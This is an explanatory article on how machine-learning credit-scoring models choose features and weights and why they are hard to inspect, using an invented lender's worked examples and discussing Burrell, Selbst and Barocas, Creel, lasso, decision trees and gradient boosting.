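# How machine-learning scoring systems choose their variables and rules, and why they are hard to inspect

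## How a learned scoring system is made

A scoring system turns facts about a person into a number that an organisation uses to decide how to treat them. Banks score loan applicants for the risk that they will not repay, and insurers, employers and public agencies score people for other purposes. A specialist can write the scoring rule by hand, but in machine learning a computer program works it out from records of past cases, and staff then apply it to new people. Such a rule can be opaque, meaning that it is hard to tell how or why a result follows from its inputs. In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to secrecy, lack of technical training and the way the models themselves work.

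### An invented lender

A small lender, invented for this example, has records of 100 past borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted. For each borrower, the lender knows three things from the day of the application: the share of the credit limit in use, the number of late payments in the previous two years, and the months spent at the current address. Each of these is a feature, a variable the model receives about a case. The recorded outcome, defaulted or repaid, is the label. The lender defines "default" as three missed payments in a row within a year. The records cover only applicants the lender accepted. Those it turned away have no label, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

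The learner is the procedure that goes through these records and sets the rule. The model is the finished rule. People often call both "the algorithm", but the learner runs on past borrowers' records before the applicant applies, and only the model scores her application.

The basic form of such a model is logistic regression, which Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe as the industry's preferred technique. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

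log-odds of default = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bkxk

Here the x's are the features, the b's are the weights, and b0 is a starting value that applies to everyone. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance of default means odds of 0.25, or one default for every four repayments, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.39. The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can be any number, positive or negative, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any log-odds z back into a probability p.

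Suppose the learner has arrived at a starting value of −2.5 and weights of 2.0 for the share of the limit in use, 0.7 for each late payment and −0.01 for each month at the address. A new applicant uses 80% of her limit, has paid late twice and moved in ten months ago. Her log-odds are

−2.5 + (2.0 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 2) − (0.01 × 10) = 0.4

which corresponds to a default probability of about 60%. That is her score. An applicant who uses 30% of his limit, has never paid late and has lived in the same place for five years comes out at −2.5, or 7.6%.

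This model has only three weights, so a person can read it. Each late payment doubles the odds of default if the other features stay the same, since e^0.7 is about 2. Each further year at the same address lowers the odds by about 11%. Doubling the odds raises the probability by a smaller factor. One more late payment would take the first applicant from 60% to 75% and the second from 7.6% to about 14%.

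### Fitting the weights and testing them

The learner searches for the weights that give the smallest error on past cases, so someone must first define error. Logistic regression usually uses log-loss. For a borrower who defaulted, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the default probability the model gave; for one who repaid, it is −ln(1 − p). If a borrower with a score of 60% defaults, the loss is 0.51. If a borrower with a score of 7.6% defaults, it is 2.58, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The learner averages the loss over all the borrowers, changes the weights by a small step in whichever direction lowers the average, and repeats until further steps bring no improvement. A model that ignored every feature and gave everyone 20% would have an average loss of 0.50 on these records, and the learner gives features weights that bring the average below that. The arithmetic is the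 same whether a column records late payments or something unrelated to credit.

This is also why a low loss on the old records proves little about how the model will do on new borrowers. The lender therefore uses 70 borrowers, 14 of whom defaulted, as training data, and keeps the other 30, 6 of whom defaulted, as test data that play no part in setting the weights. A flexible enough model could fit the 70 perfectly by relying on coincidences, such as that the two borrowers with exactly seven months at their address both defaulted. Such a rule would do badly on the 30. Fitting coincidences in the training data along with whatever pattern will recur is called overfitting.

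Lenders commonly report a model's performance on test data as its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented test data contain 6 × 24 = 144 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If the model ranks 108 of those pairs correctly, its AUC is 108/144 = 0.75.

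AUC measures only ranking, so a model that halved everyone's predicted probability of default would keep its AUC while badly understating the risk. One person's score can also change the AUC substantially when there are only six defaulters. If the defaulter with the lowest score outranks only 7 of the 24 repayers, moving that person to the top would raise the AUC to 0.87.

Someone must set a threshold, the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. If a repaid loan earns the lender £100 and a default costs it £400, lending to someone with default probability p earns 100(1 − p) − 400p on average, which is positive only if p is below 20%. With a 20% threshold, the lender turns away nine of the 30 people in the test cases, four of whom defaulted and five of whom repaid, and earns £1,100 on the remaining loans. With a 10% threshold, it turns away fifteen people, five of whom defaulted and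 ten of whom repaid, and earns £1,000 on the rest. If a default costs £900 instead, the lender earns £100 with the 20% threshold and £500 with the 10% threshold, so it should switch to the stricter one. Six more people are then refused loans, five of whom would have repaid, even though the model's weights stay the same.

### A rule from an expert and a rule from data

An experienced loan officer might have written a different rule that refuses anyone with three or more late payments, and anyone who both uses over 90% of the limit and has moved within the past year. The first applicant, who has two late payments and uses 80% of her limit, would get her loan under this rule, but the fitted model refuses her.

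The two rules may look alike on paper, but they differ in where their numbers come from, and so in how anyone can defend them. The officer could have written down a weighted sum and picked 0.7 for late payments herself. She can give a reason for stopping at three, perhaps that one or two late payments often mean a holiday or a change of bank. She may be wrong, but others can dispute her reason. The only justification for the fitted 0.7 is that, together with the other weights, it gave the lowest loss on 70 particular records. Another 70 would have given a somewhat different number. People can explain the weight afterwards, and their explanation may well be true, but it played no part in setting the weight.

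None of this makes the officer's rule better. The fitted rule has at least been tested on 30 cases that were not used to fit it, and she has probably never tested hers that way.

### What people decide and what the learner decides

People sometimes describe machine-learning systems as choosing their variables and rules without human specification. At the invented lender the work divides like this:

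| Decision | Who or what settles it | At the invented lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate features | People | Limit in use, late payments, months at address |
| Label | People | Three missed payments in a row within a year |
| Model family | People | Logistic regression |
| What counts as error | People | Log-loss, with every borrower counting equally |
| Threshold | People | 20% |
| Which features count | Learner | All three, months at address fairly little |
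| How much they count | Learner | 2.0, 0.7 and −0.01 |
| In which combinations | Learner, if the model family allows it | None |

The claim is true of the last three rows but false of the first five, several of which matter a great deal to the applicant. If nobody includes income as a feature, for example, the model cannot use it directly, however well income predicts default.

People choose the type of model, and that choice determines how much else the learner decides. Suppose late payments are a bad sign only in people who are already close to their credit limit. The three-weight formula cannot express this, because it adds the same 0.7 per late payment for everyone. A person who suspected the pattern could add a fourth feature, limit in use multiplied by late payments, and the learner would then give it a weight. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is more than 80% of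 the limit in use? if so, has there been more than one late payment?). The learner picks both the questions and their order, so it can find such combinations without anyone proposing them. Neural networks go further and compute internal variables that nobody named.

Banks have a commercial reason to let the algorithm make more of the choices. Schwartz and colleagues point out that logistic regression is often too simple to capture complicated patterns, and cite work by Alonso and Carbo in which machine-learning methods predicted default well enough to cut the capital a bank must hold by an estimated 12.4% to 17%.

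Their own experiment shows how hard the two lists can be to separate. They took loan records from Lending Club, a US lending platform, and trained a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They ranked the features by how much each contributed to that model's predictions, kept the top ten (a cut of 88.5%) and trained simpler models on those, which performed comparably to the original. So the first model's output largely determined which features were kept. But people had assembled the original list, chosen the ranking method and decided how many features to keep, and the method lets experts revise the selection afterwards.

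Banks seem to control the process in a similar way. In 2025 supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities held workshops with 13 banks from nine countries. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that, according to the banks, experts review a model's parameters during development and testing. None of the 13 lets a model keep learning once it is in use, so the weights stay fixed until the bank refits or replaces the model. These are self-reports from a small sample, and the ECB did not assess them as a supervisor.

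Human involvement is less certain when a lending decision is made. The same banks said that their credit models support a human decision-maker, except for small consumer loans, which the ECB's summary describes as "sometimes" automated on one page and "often" automated on another. Banks also disagreed about what keeping a human involved means, and at some of them it meant only explaining the decision to customers who asked.

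### How common learned scoring is

Schwartz and colleagues report that 54.12% of European banks were using AI for credit scoring and creditworthiness assessment as of November 2024, citing the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator. The EBA's chapter *Special topic – Artificial intelligence*, which draws on a survey of banks, says more loosely that most EU banks use AI in this and several related areas. The percentage may come from 46 of the 85 banks that answered the spring round of the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024), since 46 out of 85 is 54.12%. If so, one bank more or less would change the figure by over a percentage point.

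A bigger difficulty is that the EBA's chapter lists regression analysis among the AI methods that banks use, so the 54% could include banks with nothing newer than logistic regression. The share appears much smaller in the ECB's figures. According to the ECB's workshop summary, the ten participants with AI credit scoring made up about 67% of the large supervised banks reporting such systems in production, which implies roughly 15 banks. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) write in *AI's impact on banking* that 110 large banks reported data for 2024, so the share would be near 14%. The two surveys cover different banks, and the ECB's figure leaves out systems not yet in production, but differing definitions of AI probably explain a good part of the gap. Singh and colleagues note that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

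More recent headline figures cover AI of every sort, including chatbots and minute-taking, so they do not settle the matter. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks deploying AI at 92%. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, gives a figure of more than 85% for large supervised banks. The spring round of the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) is more useful because it asked 85 banks which technique they use for which purpose.

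Learned scoring is ordinary practice in European banks if "learned" means that the weights come from past cases. The AI percentages partly track something narrower, the spread of newer model families. Schwartz and colleagues say that logistic regression and its close relatives still dominate the modelling of default. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* likewise describes such models as well established and broadly used in banking. In it, the ECB asked EU lawmakers to exclude them from the AI Act's high-risk category when a bank uses them on their own for credit scoring, arguing that a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains how they work. Where the workshop banks had adopted what they call AI, they mostly used models built from decision trees, often alongside the older tools. None reported using generative AI to score borrowers, citing development time,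 cost and doubts about whether they could trust it.

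## Burrell's three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (*Big Data & Society*, 2016), Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the way a learner arrives at a rule and the way people reason. Any of these could keep the applicant whom the invented lender scored at 60% from learning why it refused her. The lender may decline to show her the model. It may show her the formula, but she may not know what log-odds are. Or the model may be so complicated that the lender's own analysts cannot say what decided the outcome. Burrell proposes a different remedy for each kind. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, start from much the same premise, that the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case.

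### Secrecy and lack of skill

Companies and public agencies keep scoring rules secret for both good and bad reasons. They may want to stop competitors from copying a rule that was expensive to develop, or stop people from exploiting it. A spammer who knew a filter's weights, for example, could write messages that get past it. But secrecy can also hide a rule that its owner would be embarrassed to defend. Burrell proposes disclosure, compelled by law if necessary. If publishing the code would invite abuse, a trusted auditor can examine it confidentially.

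She draws here on the law professor Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* (2015) takes a dark view of corporate secrecy. Pasquale compares the situation to a one-way mirror, since search, reputation and finance companies learn more and more about individuals, who learn very little about the companies. In finance, he argues, technical complexity helps keep outsiders away, in addition to secrecy and laws against economic espionage. He asks how much companies should disclose, to whom and when, and does not call for them to publish everything.

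One of Pasquale's cases shows how little disclosure is sometimes needed to explain a result. In September 2011, supporters of Occupy Wall Street noticed that their hashtags were missing from Twitter's list of trending topics and accused the company of censorship. Twitter replied that the list depended on how quickly a topic was gaining tweets, not on how popular it was. This explained, without anyone having to read code, how a much-used hashtag could be absent, although the protesters had to take Twitter's word for it.

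Lack of skill is a different obstacle because disclosure does not remove it. Most people cannot read code, and most loan applicants have never used a logarithm outside school. Burrell proposes educating both the public and people such as journalists who might examine systems on the public's behalf. This would work well for the invented lender's three-weight formula, because the applicant could learn the arithmetic in an afternoon or find someone who already knows it.

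Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's scheme and argue that neither obstacle has much to do with machine learning. The loan officer who keeps her rule in her head is as secretive as a company with a trade secret. Selbst and Barocas also distinguish two kinds of secrecy. People may know that a score exists but not how it works, or they may not know that it exists. The second kind is common where scoring companies sell to other businesses and don't deal with the people they score.

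Selbst and Barocas point out that applicants who respond to a published rule may become safer borrowers, a possibility lenders tend to leave out when they worry about gaming. If an applicant learns that the share of her credit limit in use counts against her and pays it down from 80% to 30%, her predicted chance of default falls from 60% to about 35%. She may have only made her application look better. But owing less may also make her less likely to default, and then the lender has no reason to call it gaming. The lender can't tell which is true from the weight of 2.0, because the learner fitted it to people who had not seen the rule.

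### The mismatch with human reasoning

The third kind of opacity remains even when the model is public and the reader is an expert. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Each feature is a dimension, and a learning algorithm may adjust thousands of weights together to reduce a single measure of error, whereas people weigh a few considerations and want each one to mean something.

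Burrell acknowledges that large programs written by hand are also hard to follow, since many programmers contribute to them over many years. But somebody wrote each part of such a program for a purpose. The code for a learned model may be short and tidy, and the difficulty comes from how it interacts with the data. An expert who reads the dozen lines that fit a logistic regression can't tell from them whether late payments will get a weight of 0.7 or 0.2.

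Her remedies for this kind are less direct. One is to avoid machine learning where the stakes are high. Another is to simplify the model, for example by reducing the number of features. A third is to test whether the results discriminate unfairly, without examining the model's inner workings. The third may be the most practical, but it doesn't tell a refused applicant why she was refused.

Burrell found some support for the first remedy in industry. Researchers at FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, told her that they avoided machine learning. They presumably meant only newer techniques, and only for credit scores. A points table whose points come from past borrowers' records is already a learned model in the sense used here, and FICO also sold Falcon, a fraud-detection system based on neural networks, which it had acquired in 2002 when it bought the developer,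 HNC Software. By 2018, however, one of the company's scientists, Gerald Fahner, was describing a compromise in which a large collection of decision trees guides the design of a scorecard that people can still read. Outsiders cannot easily check how far the scores that lenders buy follow that research, because FICO keeps the formula secret. Secrecy can therefore also hide whether a model is hard to understand.

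### A network that reads digits

Burrell illustrates the mismatch with two small models, which she ran and altered herself. The first is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It has a hidden layer, a set of internal variables between the image and the answer. Each of the 25 hidden units multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Each unit is in effect a small logistic regression on the pixels, except that nobody has specified what it should predict. Ten output units, one for each digit, then combine the 25 numbers in the same way, and the digit with the highest output is the network's answer.

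Someone designing such a system by hand might have one unit detect a closed loop, which would suggest a 0, 6, 8 or 9, and another detect a vertical stroke. Burrell displayed the weights of the hidden units as images to see whether the network had done anything similar. The network had divided the task into 25 parts, but they did not correspond to strokes, loops or anything else a person would recognise.

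When she trained the network again on the same data, the weights came out different. Training starts from random weights, because hidden units that started with the same weights would receive the same corrections and stay identical. From a different starting point, the small steps that reduce the error lead to different final weights. The invented lender's logistic regression would reach the same three weights from any starting point, given the same 70 records, because its log-loss has a single lowest point, provided that no feature merely duplicates the others.

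Two lists of weights can look entirely different and still describe the same rule. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's answer for every digit unchanged, and the 25 units can be arranged in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways. Burrell's second run shows that no particular weight has a fixed role, but comparing the weights from the two runs can't establish whether the two networks would classify the same smudged 7 differently.

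### A spam filter with every weight on show

The second model is a spam filter with a vocabulary of 1,899 words. It checks only which of these words an email contains, ignoring word order and grammar. Each word has a weight, as each variable does in the lender's formula, and the filter classes an email as spam if the weights of the words in it add up to a high enough total.

Burrell tried the spam filter on a well-known type of fraud, in which a stranger, often supposedly in Nigeria, asks for help in moving a fortune. The word "Nigeria", which a person might well pick as a telltale sign, has a weight of −0.001861, so it counts very slightly towards classifying an email as legitimate. The words "our" and "click" have weights of 0.500810 and 0.464474, so both count towards spam, and "our" counts about 269 times as much as "Nigeria".

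She then removed the references to money and the word "please" from a scam email that the filter had caught, and the filter no longer classed it as spam. Most readers would still have recognised the email as the same kind of fraud from its story, but the filter used only the words.

Burrell therefore warns that a common form of explanation, a short list of the words that counted most, is incomplete at best and false reassurance at worst. An invented email shows how such a list can be incomplete. The email contains "our" and "click", which together contribute 0.965, and 80 other vocabulary words, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, which together contribute −0.80. With a starting value of −0.10, the total is 0.065, which is above the cut-off of zero, so the email is classed as spam. A list of the top two words would be accurate but would omit the 80 words that almost cancelled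 them. Deleting just one of those 80, with a weight of only 0.07, would bring the total below zero, and the email would no longer be classed as spam.

False reassurance comes from how the reader interprets the list. Someone who sees "our" and "click" may suppose that the filter has learned to spot pushy advertising. Because that sounds sensible, they stop asking questions and never find out that a fraudulent message can get through if it doesn't mention money.

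Burrell's conclusion holds for models that spread their decisions over many small contributions, but it is much weaker for a model with three features, or for a larger one in which a few features account for most of the score. For the first applicant at the invented lender, the limit in use contributed 1.6 to the log-odds, late payments 1.4 and months at the address −0.1, so a list of the top two features leaves out almost nothing specific to her. Researchers can test how faithful an explanation is, but they cannot tell from Burrell's filter alone how often short lists mislead in practice.

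### What visible weights leave unexplained

The spam filter is an odd example of the mismatch. It is linear, meaning that each word adds a fixed amount to the score whatever the other words are, and Burrell could print every weight. There are 2 to the power of 1,899 possible combinations of words, but nobody needs to examine them one by one. A spreadsheet can lay open the decision on any email by listing the words present, sorting them by weight, showing the total and working out which deletions would change the verdict.

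It is still unclear why the weights have these values. A weight measures what a word adds once the filter has taken all the other words into account. "Nigeria" may have a weight near zero because other words in scam emails already identify them, or because few of the training emails mentioned the country. In the second case, the filter might do badly on a new wave of scams. The printed weights are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires going back to the training emails.

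Even a good statistical answer might not satisfy someone who wants a reason. Perhaps spammers in that collection often wrote "our product" and "our offer". That would explain how the learner came to give "our" half a point, but it would not make the word a sign of dishonesty. Burrell treats this difficulty as part of the mismatch when she refers to human styles of interpretation, and her paper does not clearly separate it from the difficulty of following a complicated rule.

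Selbst and Barocas do separate them. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them in practice. Their test, borrowed from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can mentally work through how inputs become outputs. They call a model nonintuitive if people can follow the rule but cannot make sense of the relationship behind it. They avoid "counterintuitive" because it suggests that the model contradicted people's expectations, whereas in the cases they have in mind, people have no intuition either way. One of their examples, from the law professor Paul Ohm, is a marketer who knows which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast.

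Selbst and Barocas identify four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow. A linear model's output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. A monotonic model's output always moves in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, unlike a decision tree that treats 81% of a credit limit very differently from 80%. A model with few dimensions has few variables to keep in mind. Burrell's filter is linear and monotonic, and continuity matters little when a word is either present or absent. Only the number of words makes the filter hard to follow. The digit network has many inputs and is also nonlinear, so it is a better example of inscrutability.

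The distinction also limits one of Burrell's remedies. Cutting the vocabulary from 1,899 words to 20 would make the filter easy to follow, but "our" might still be at the top of the list, and its place there would be no easier to explain. When a rule is nonintuitive, Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how developers built the model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under, and they want developers to document this. They do not think replacing correlations with causes would solve the problem, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as complicated and surprising.

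The opposite risk with familiar features is that people accept them too readily. When a model predicts a lower chance of default for people who have lived at one address for years, "stability" seems to explain it. That explanation may be true, but the learning algorithm did not use it to set the weight of −0.01. It might have set the same weight if the real reason were that older borrowers both move less and default less. People are likely to question "our" but accept months at the address, even though the evidence for the two is much the same.

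### The algorithm, the code and the run

Parts of a system other than its learned rule can also be opaque to experts. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) focuses on opacity that affects knowledgeable people, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill. She divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the logical rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means understanding how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with specific hardware and data. A system can have any one of these without the others.

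The invented lender has functional transparency, since its rule is one line of arithmetic. But suppose a fault in the address database makes the program read a blank as zero months. The second applicant, who has lived in the same place for five years, now scores 13% instead of 7.6%, and the lender would refuse him because his score is above the 10% threshold. Examining the weights would not reveal the fault, because they are correct and the program applied them correctly. To find it, someone must look at the values that went into his score that day.

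Creel gives a real example of the same blind spot. Some courts use scores that estimate the risk of reoffending, often based partly on the number of previous arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence, the scores reproduce that bias. A defendant can't detect it by reading the formula or the code and would need to know how the data were produced, which is difficult to find out.

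Creel's analysis changes two of Burrell's claims. Burrell ties the opacity that even experts can't overcome closely to machine learning, whereas Creel finds it in software that people wrote by hand. Climate models, for instance, combine many smaller models, and programmers make them work together by adding local fixes that have no basis in theory. Once there are enough of these fixes, nobody fully understands the whole model. In cosmology, researchers who compared two standard software packages found coding errors that the field hadn't known about. A bank could check its scoring code in the same way by having a second team write it independently.

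Creel is also more exact about what "the algorithm" means, since people can understand the learner without understanding the model. For a small network like Burrell's, an expert can know the training procedure and trace every multiplication for a given image. This is tedious, since the network has 10,285 weights and starting values if the images measure 20 by 20 pixels. By Creel's account, the expert still lacks functional transparency, because the trace does not explain why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributes. Someone who says "we know how the algorithm works" may therefore be right about the learner without giving an applicant any information about the model that scored her.

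### How a network learns and what it has learned

In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge made a related distinction between two kinds of opacity in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The first concerns how a network's function changes in response to data during training, and the second concerns what the network has learned by the end. He argues that reducing one will not necessarily reduce the other.

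Burrell found that her digit network learned different weights on a second run and that its 25 hidden units were hard to interpret. She presents both observations as signs of one mismatch, but on Boge's account they are evidence of two different gaps in knowledge. The weights differed because the second run had a different random start. A programmer can fix that start, so that the same data produce exactly the same weights every time, and can record each step of the training. This explains much about how the network reached its final state, but it doesn't make the hidden units any easier to interpret.

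Boge contrasts deep networks with older scientific models. In the equation for a pendulum that gradually comes to rest, one symbol stands for friction and another for frequency, and they had those meanings before anyone fitted numbers to them. The weights in a deep network have no assigned meaning. People know what goes in and what the output represents, but they have to interpret anything in between later. Boge accepts that researchers can sometimes match a unit to something recognisable, such as an edge in a photograph, but he argues that a network can predict well without anyone having done so.

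He is writing about science, where the danger is a discovery that nobody can explain, and his concern applies only partly to credit scoring. The weights in a logistic regression have a meaning, as the lender's 0.7 for each late payment does, and its inputs usually have names. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that models for deciding on credit and similar opportunities mostly use features that experts have defined by hand, such as length of employment, so nameless internal variables will usually not be a problem. This holds only as long as lenders keep to such features and to models that use them directly. A neural network trained on the same named columns will have hidden units as nameless as those in the digit recogniser.

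Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, objects to the idea that any system is wholly inscrutable and argues that opacity arises from the power relations around software. This partly answers a bank that says its model is too complex to explain. However obscure the model's weights are, the bank chose the label, the candidate features and the threshold, and somebody there judged the model good enough to use. The bank can give reasons for all of these decisions, and if it refuses, the obstacle is secrecy. But those reasons concern the model as a whole. A lender with a large neural network could tell the applicant how it defined default, how well the model ranked the borrowers in the test data and why it set the threshold at 20%, and still be unable to tell her which facts about her produced the 60%.

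## How a learner selects variables and sets rules

How the learner built the model partly determines whether a lender can tell an applicant which facts counted against her. The invented lender had only three features, and its logistic regression used all of them. A lender with 300 candidate features may want a learner that also selects among them. The lasso drops some features by setting their weights to exactly zero, and a decision tree leaves some out of its tests. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees.

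### The lasso

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wanted to combine the advantages of two older methods. Subset selection keeps some features and drops the rest. This gives a short formula, but a small change in the data can give a very different one. Ridge regression shrinks all the weights towards zero and is steadier, but it never drops a feature. The lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") shrinks some weights and sets others to zero. It minimises

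(sum of squared errors)/(2n) + λ(|b1| + |b2| + ... + |bk|)

Here n is the number of training cases, the b's are the weights, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of weight. Squared error suits a label that is a quantity. For a yes-or-no label such as default, the software package glmnet replaces squared error with a loss based on probabilities, as in the lender's logistic regression.

The features need to be on a common scale first, because otherwise their units affect the penalty. A weight of −0.01 per month at the current address is the same rule as −0.12 per year, but the lasso penalizes the second twelve times as much. A lender could therefore make the lasso drop the feature by recording it in years instead of months.

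Suppose the lender wants to predict how many days a borrower will fall behind. It has standardised the label and four features, so each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The features are uncorrelated, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. Without a penalty, the weights would be 0.50 for the share of the limit in use, 0.30 for late payments, 0.08 for recent credit applications and −0.05 for months at the address.

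Because the features are uncorrelated, the learner can set each weight separately. Suppose a feature's weight would be c without the penalty, where c is positive. Setting the weight to b instead raises the error term by ½(b − c)² and adds a penalty of λb. Increasing b slightly from zero lowers the error term at a rate of c and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so the learner moves the weight from zero only if c is larger than λ. As the weight grows, each further step lowers the error by less, and the learner stops when the two rates are equal, at b = c − λ. Negative weights work the same way with the signs reversed.

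With λ at 0.10, the four weights become 0.40, 0.20, 0 and 0. Ridge regression would instead divide every weight by the same number, so 0.08 might become 0.07 but never zero.

A formula with two features is easy to read, but a feature with zero weight may still be predictive. Months at the address helped to predict lateness in the training data, but the lasso dropped it because the improvement was smaller than the penalty for including it. The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, in this case from 0.50 to 0.40. Tibshirani shows that when there are at least three features and they are correlated, a lasso weight can even have the opposite sign from the weight in the unpenalised model. A reader who takes the sign as a fact about borrowers could then have the relationship backwards.

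### How the data set the penalty

The value of λ determines which features survive, and the learner usually chooses it from the data too, by cross-validation. The lender randomly divides its 70 training borrowers into five groups of 14. For each candidate λ, the learner fits the model on four groups and measures its error on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. It averages the five errors for each λ, picks the λ with the lowest average and refits the model on all 70 borrowers. Tibshirani did this with 15 candidate values, which took 75 fits.

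The invented lender's results might look like this:

| λ | Limit in use | Late payments | Credit applications | Months at address | Average error on held-out groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

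The learner picks a λ of 0.10, and two features drop out. People supplied the candidate features and the list of λ values, and decided that the lowest error should win. But nobody considered whether recent credit applications should count. The lender ignores them because an error of 0.69 is lower than an error of 0.70. Another random division of the same 70 borrowers could easily reverse that order, and credit applications would return with a weight of 0.03.

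In his own medical example, Tibshirani used eight clinical measures to predict the level of an antigen in men about to have prostate surgery. The lasso kept three of them: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. He then refitted the model on 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90% of the weights the lasso assigned included zero for every measure except cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion. The evidence for prostate weight was therefore weaker than for the other two, but a reader could not tell this from the finished formula, where all three appear in the same way.

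### Decision trees

A decision tree selects features by searching for the question that best separates defaulters from repayers. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters. This is the chance that two borrowers drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, had different outcomes. It is zero if everyone defaulted or everyone repaid, and peaks at 0.5 when the group is evenly divided.

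For simplicity, suppose the tree uses all 100 of the lender's records. Twenty of the borrowers defaulted, so the impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The learner sorts the borrowers by each feature in turn and tries a cut between every pair of neighbouring values, at most 99 cuts per feature. For each cut, it calculates the impurity of the two resulting groups, takes the average weighted by group size, and subtracts that average from 0.32.

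Suppose 30 borrowers use more than 75% of their limit and 15 of them defaulted, against 5 of the other 70. Splitting there lowers the impurity by

0.32 − (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.133) = 0.077

Of the 40 borrowers who had spent under 12 months at their address, 12 defaulted, against 8 of the other 60. This split lowers the impurity by only

0.32 − (0.40 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.231) = 0.013

If no other cut does better, the learner takes the first one and repeats the whole search separately within each of the two groups. In these invented records it next splits the heavy users by late payments and the others by time at the address:

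| Limit in use | Second question | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 75% | Two or more late payments | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Over 75% | At most one late payment | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| 75% or less | Under 12 months at address | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 75% or less | 12 months or more at address | 45 | 1 | 2% |

The applicant who uses 80% of her limit and has paid late twice gets a score of 83%, compared with 60% from the logistic regression. She can follow the tree without arithmetic. The tree gets harder to read as it grows, because each extra level can double the number of end groups, and a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024. Anyone can still read one applicant's path as a list of ten conditions, but they would have to compare paths throughout the tree to see what it does overall, such as whether a late payment ever counts in an applicant's favor.

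A tree diagram can also make the choice of questions look better founded than it is. The learner picks whichever question is best at that moment and never revisits the choice. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of a popular software library, explains that practical programs take this shortcut because finding the best possible tree is computationally very hard, so they cannot guarantee the best result. It also warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

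The invented tree is fragile in the same way. Credit use was the best first split by a clear margin, but among the 70 lighter users, splitting on time at the address lowers the impurity by only about 0.009. If one of the four defaulters who had recently moved had been at her address for 13 months instead of 11, that reduction would fall to 0.003. The learner might then choose a different question, which could change every question below it. Setting a maximum depth or a minimum number of borrowers per group can limit this, but people have to choose those settings, usually by cross-validation again.

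### Gradient boosting

A single tree gives everyone in an end group the same score, so it is often a rather coarse predictor. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out a general method, gradient boosting, for building a model in small additive steps. When the steps are trees, each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees left behind:

new score = old score + ν × (prediction of the new tree)

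The learning rate ν (nu) is a small number such as 0.1, which stops any one tree from changing the scores much.

The lender's records can be used to work through the first few steps. For simplicity, each tree splits the borrowers once, by either credit use or time at the address, and the learner measures squared error on a label of 1 for default and 0 for repayment. (Lenders would more likely use log-loss and add the trees up as log-odds.) Every borrower's score starts at 20%, the overall default rate, so a defaulter's error is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and a repayer's is −0.20. The average error is 0.30 among the 30 heavy users and about −0.13 among the other 70. The first tree predicts those two averages, and with ν at 0.1 the score rises to 23% for heavy users and falls to 18.7% for the rest.

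The second tree does the same with the remaining errors, raising the heavy users' score to 25.7% and lowering the others' to 17.6%. The first eleven trees all split on credit use. After the eleventh, the scores are 40.6% and 11.2%, and a split on time at the address removes more of the remaining error than another split on credit use. The twelfth tree therefore adds 0.8 percentage points for people who moved within the past year and subtracts 0.5 points for everyone else.

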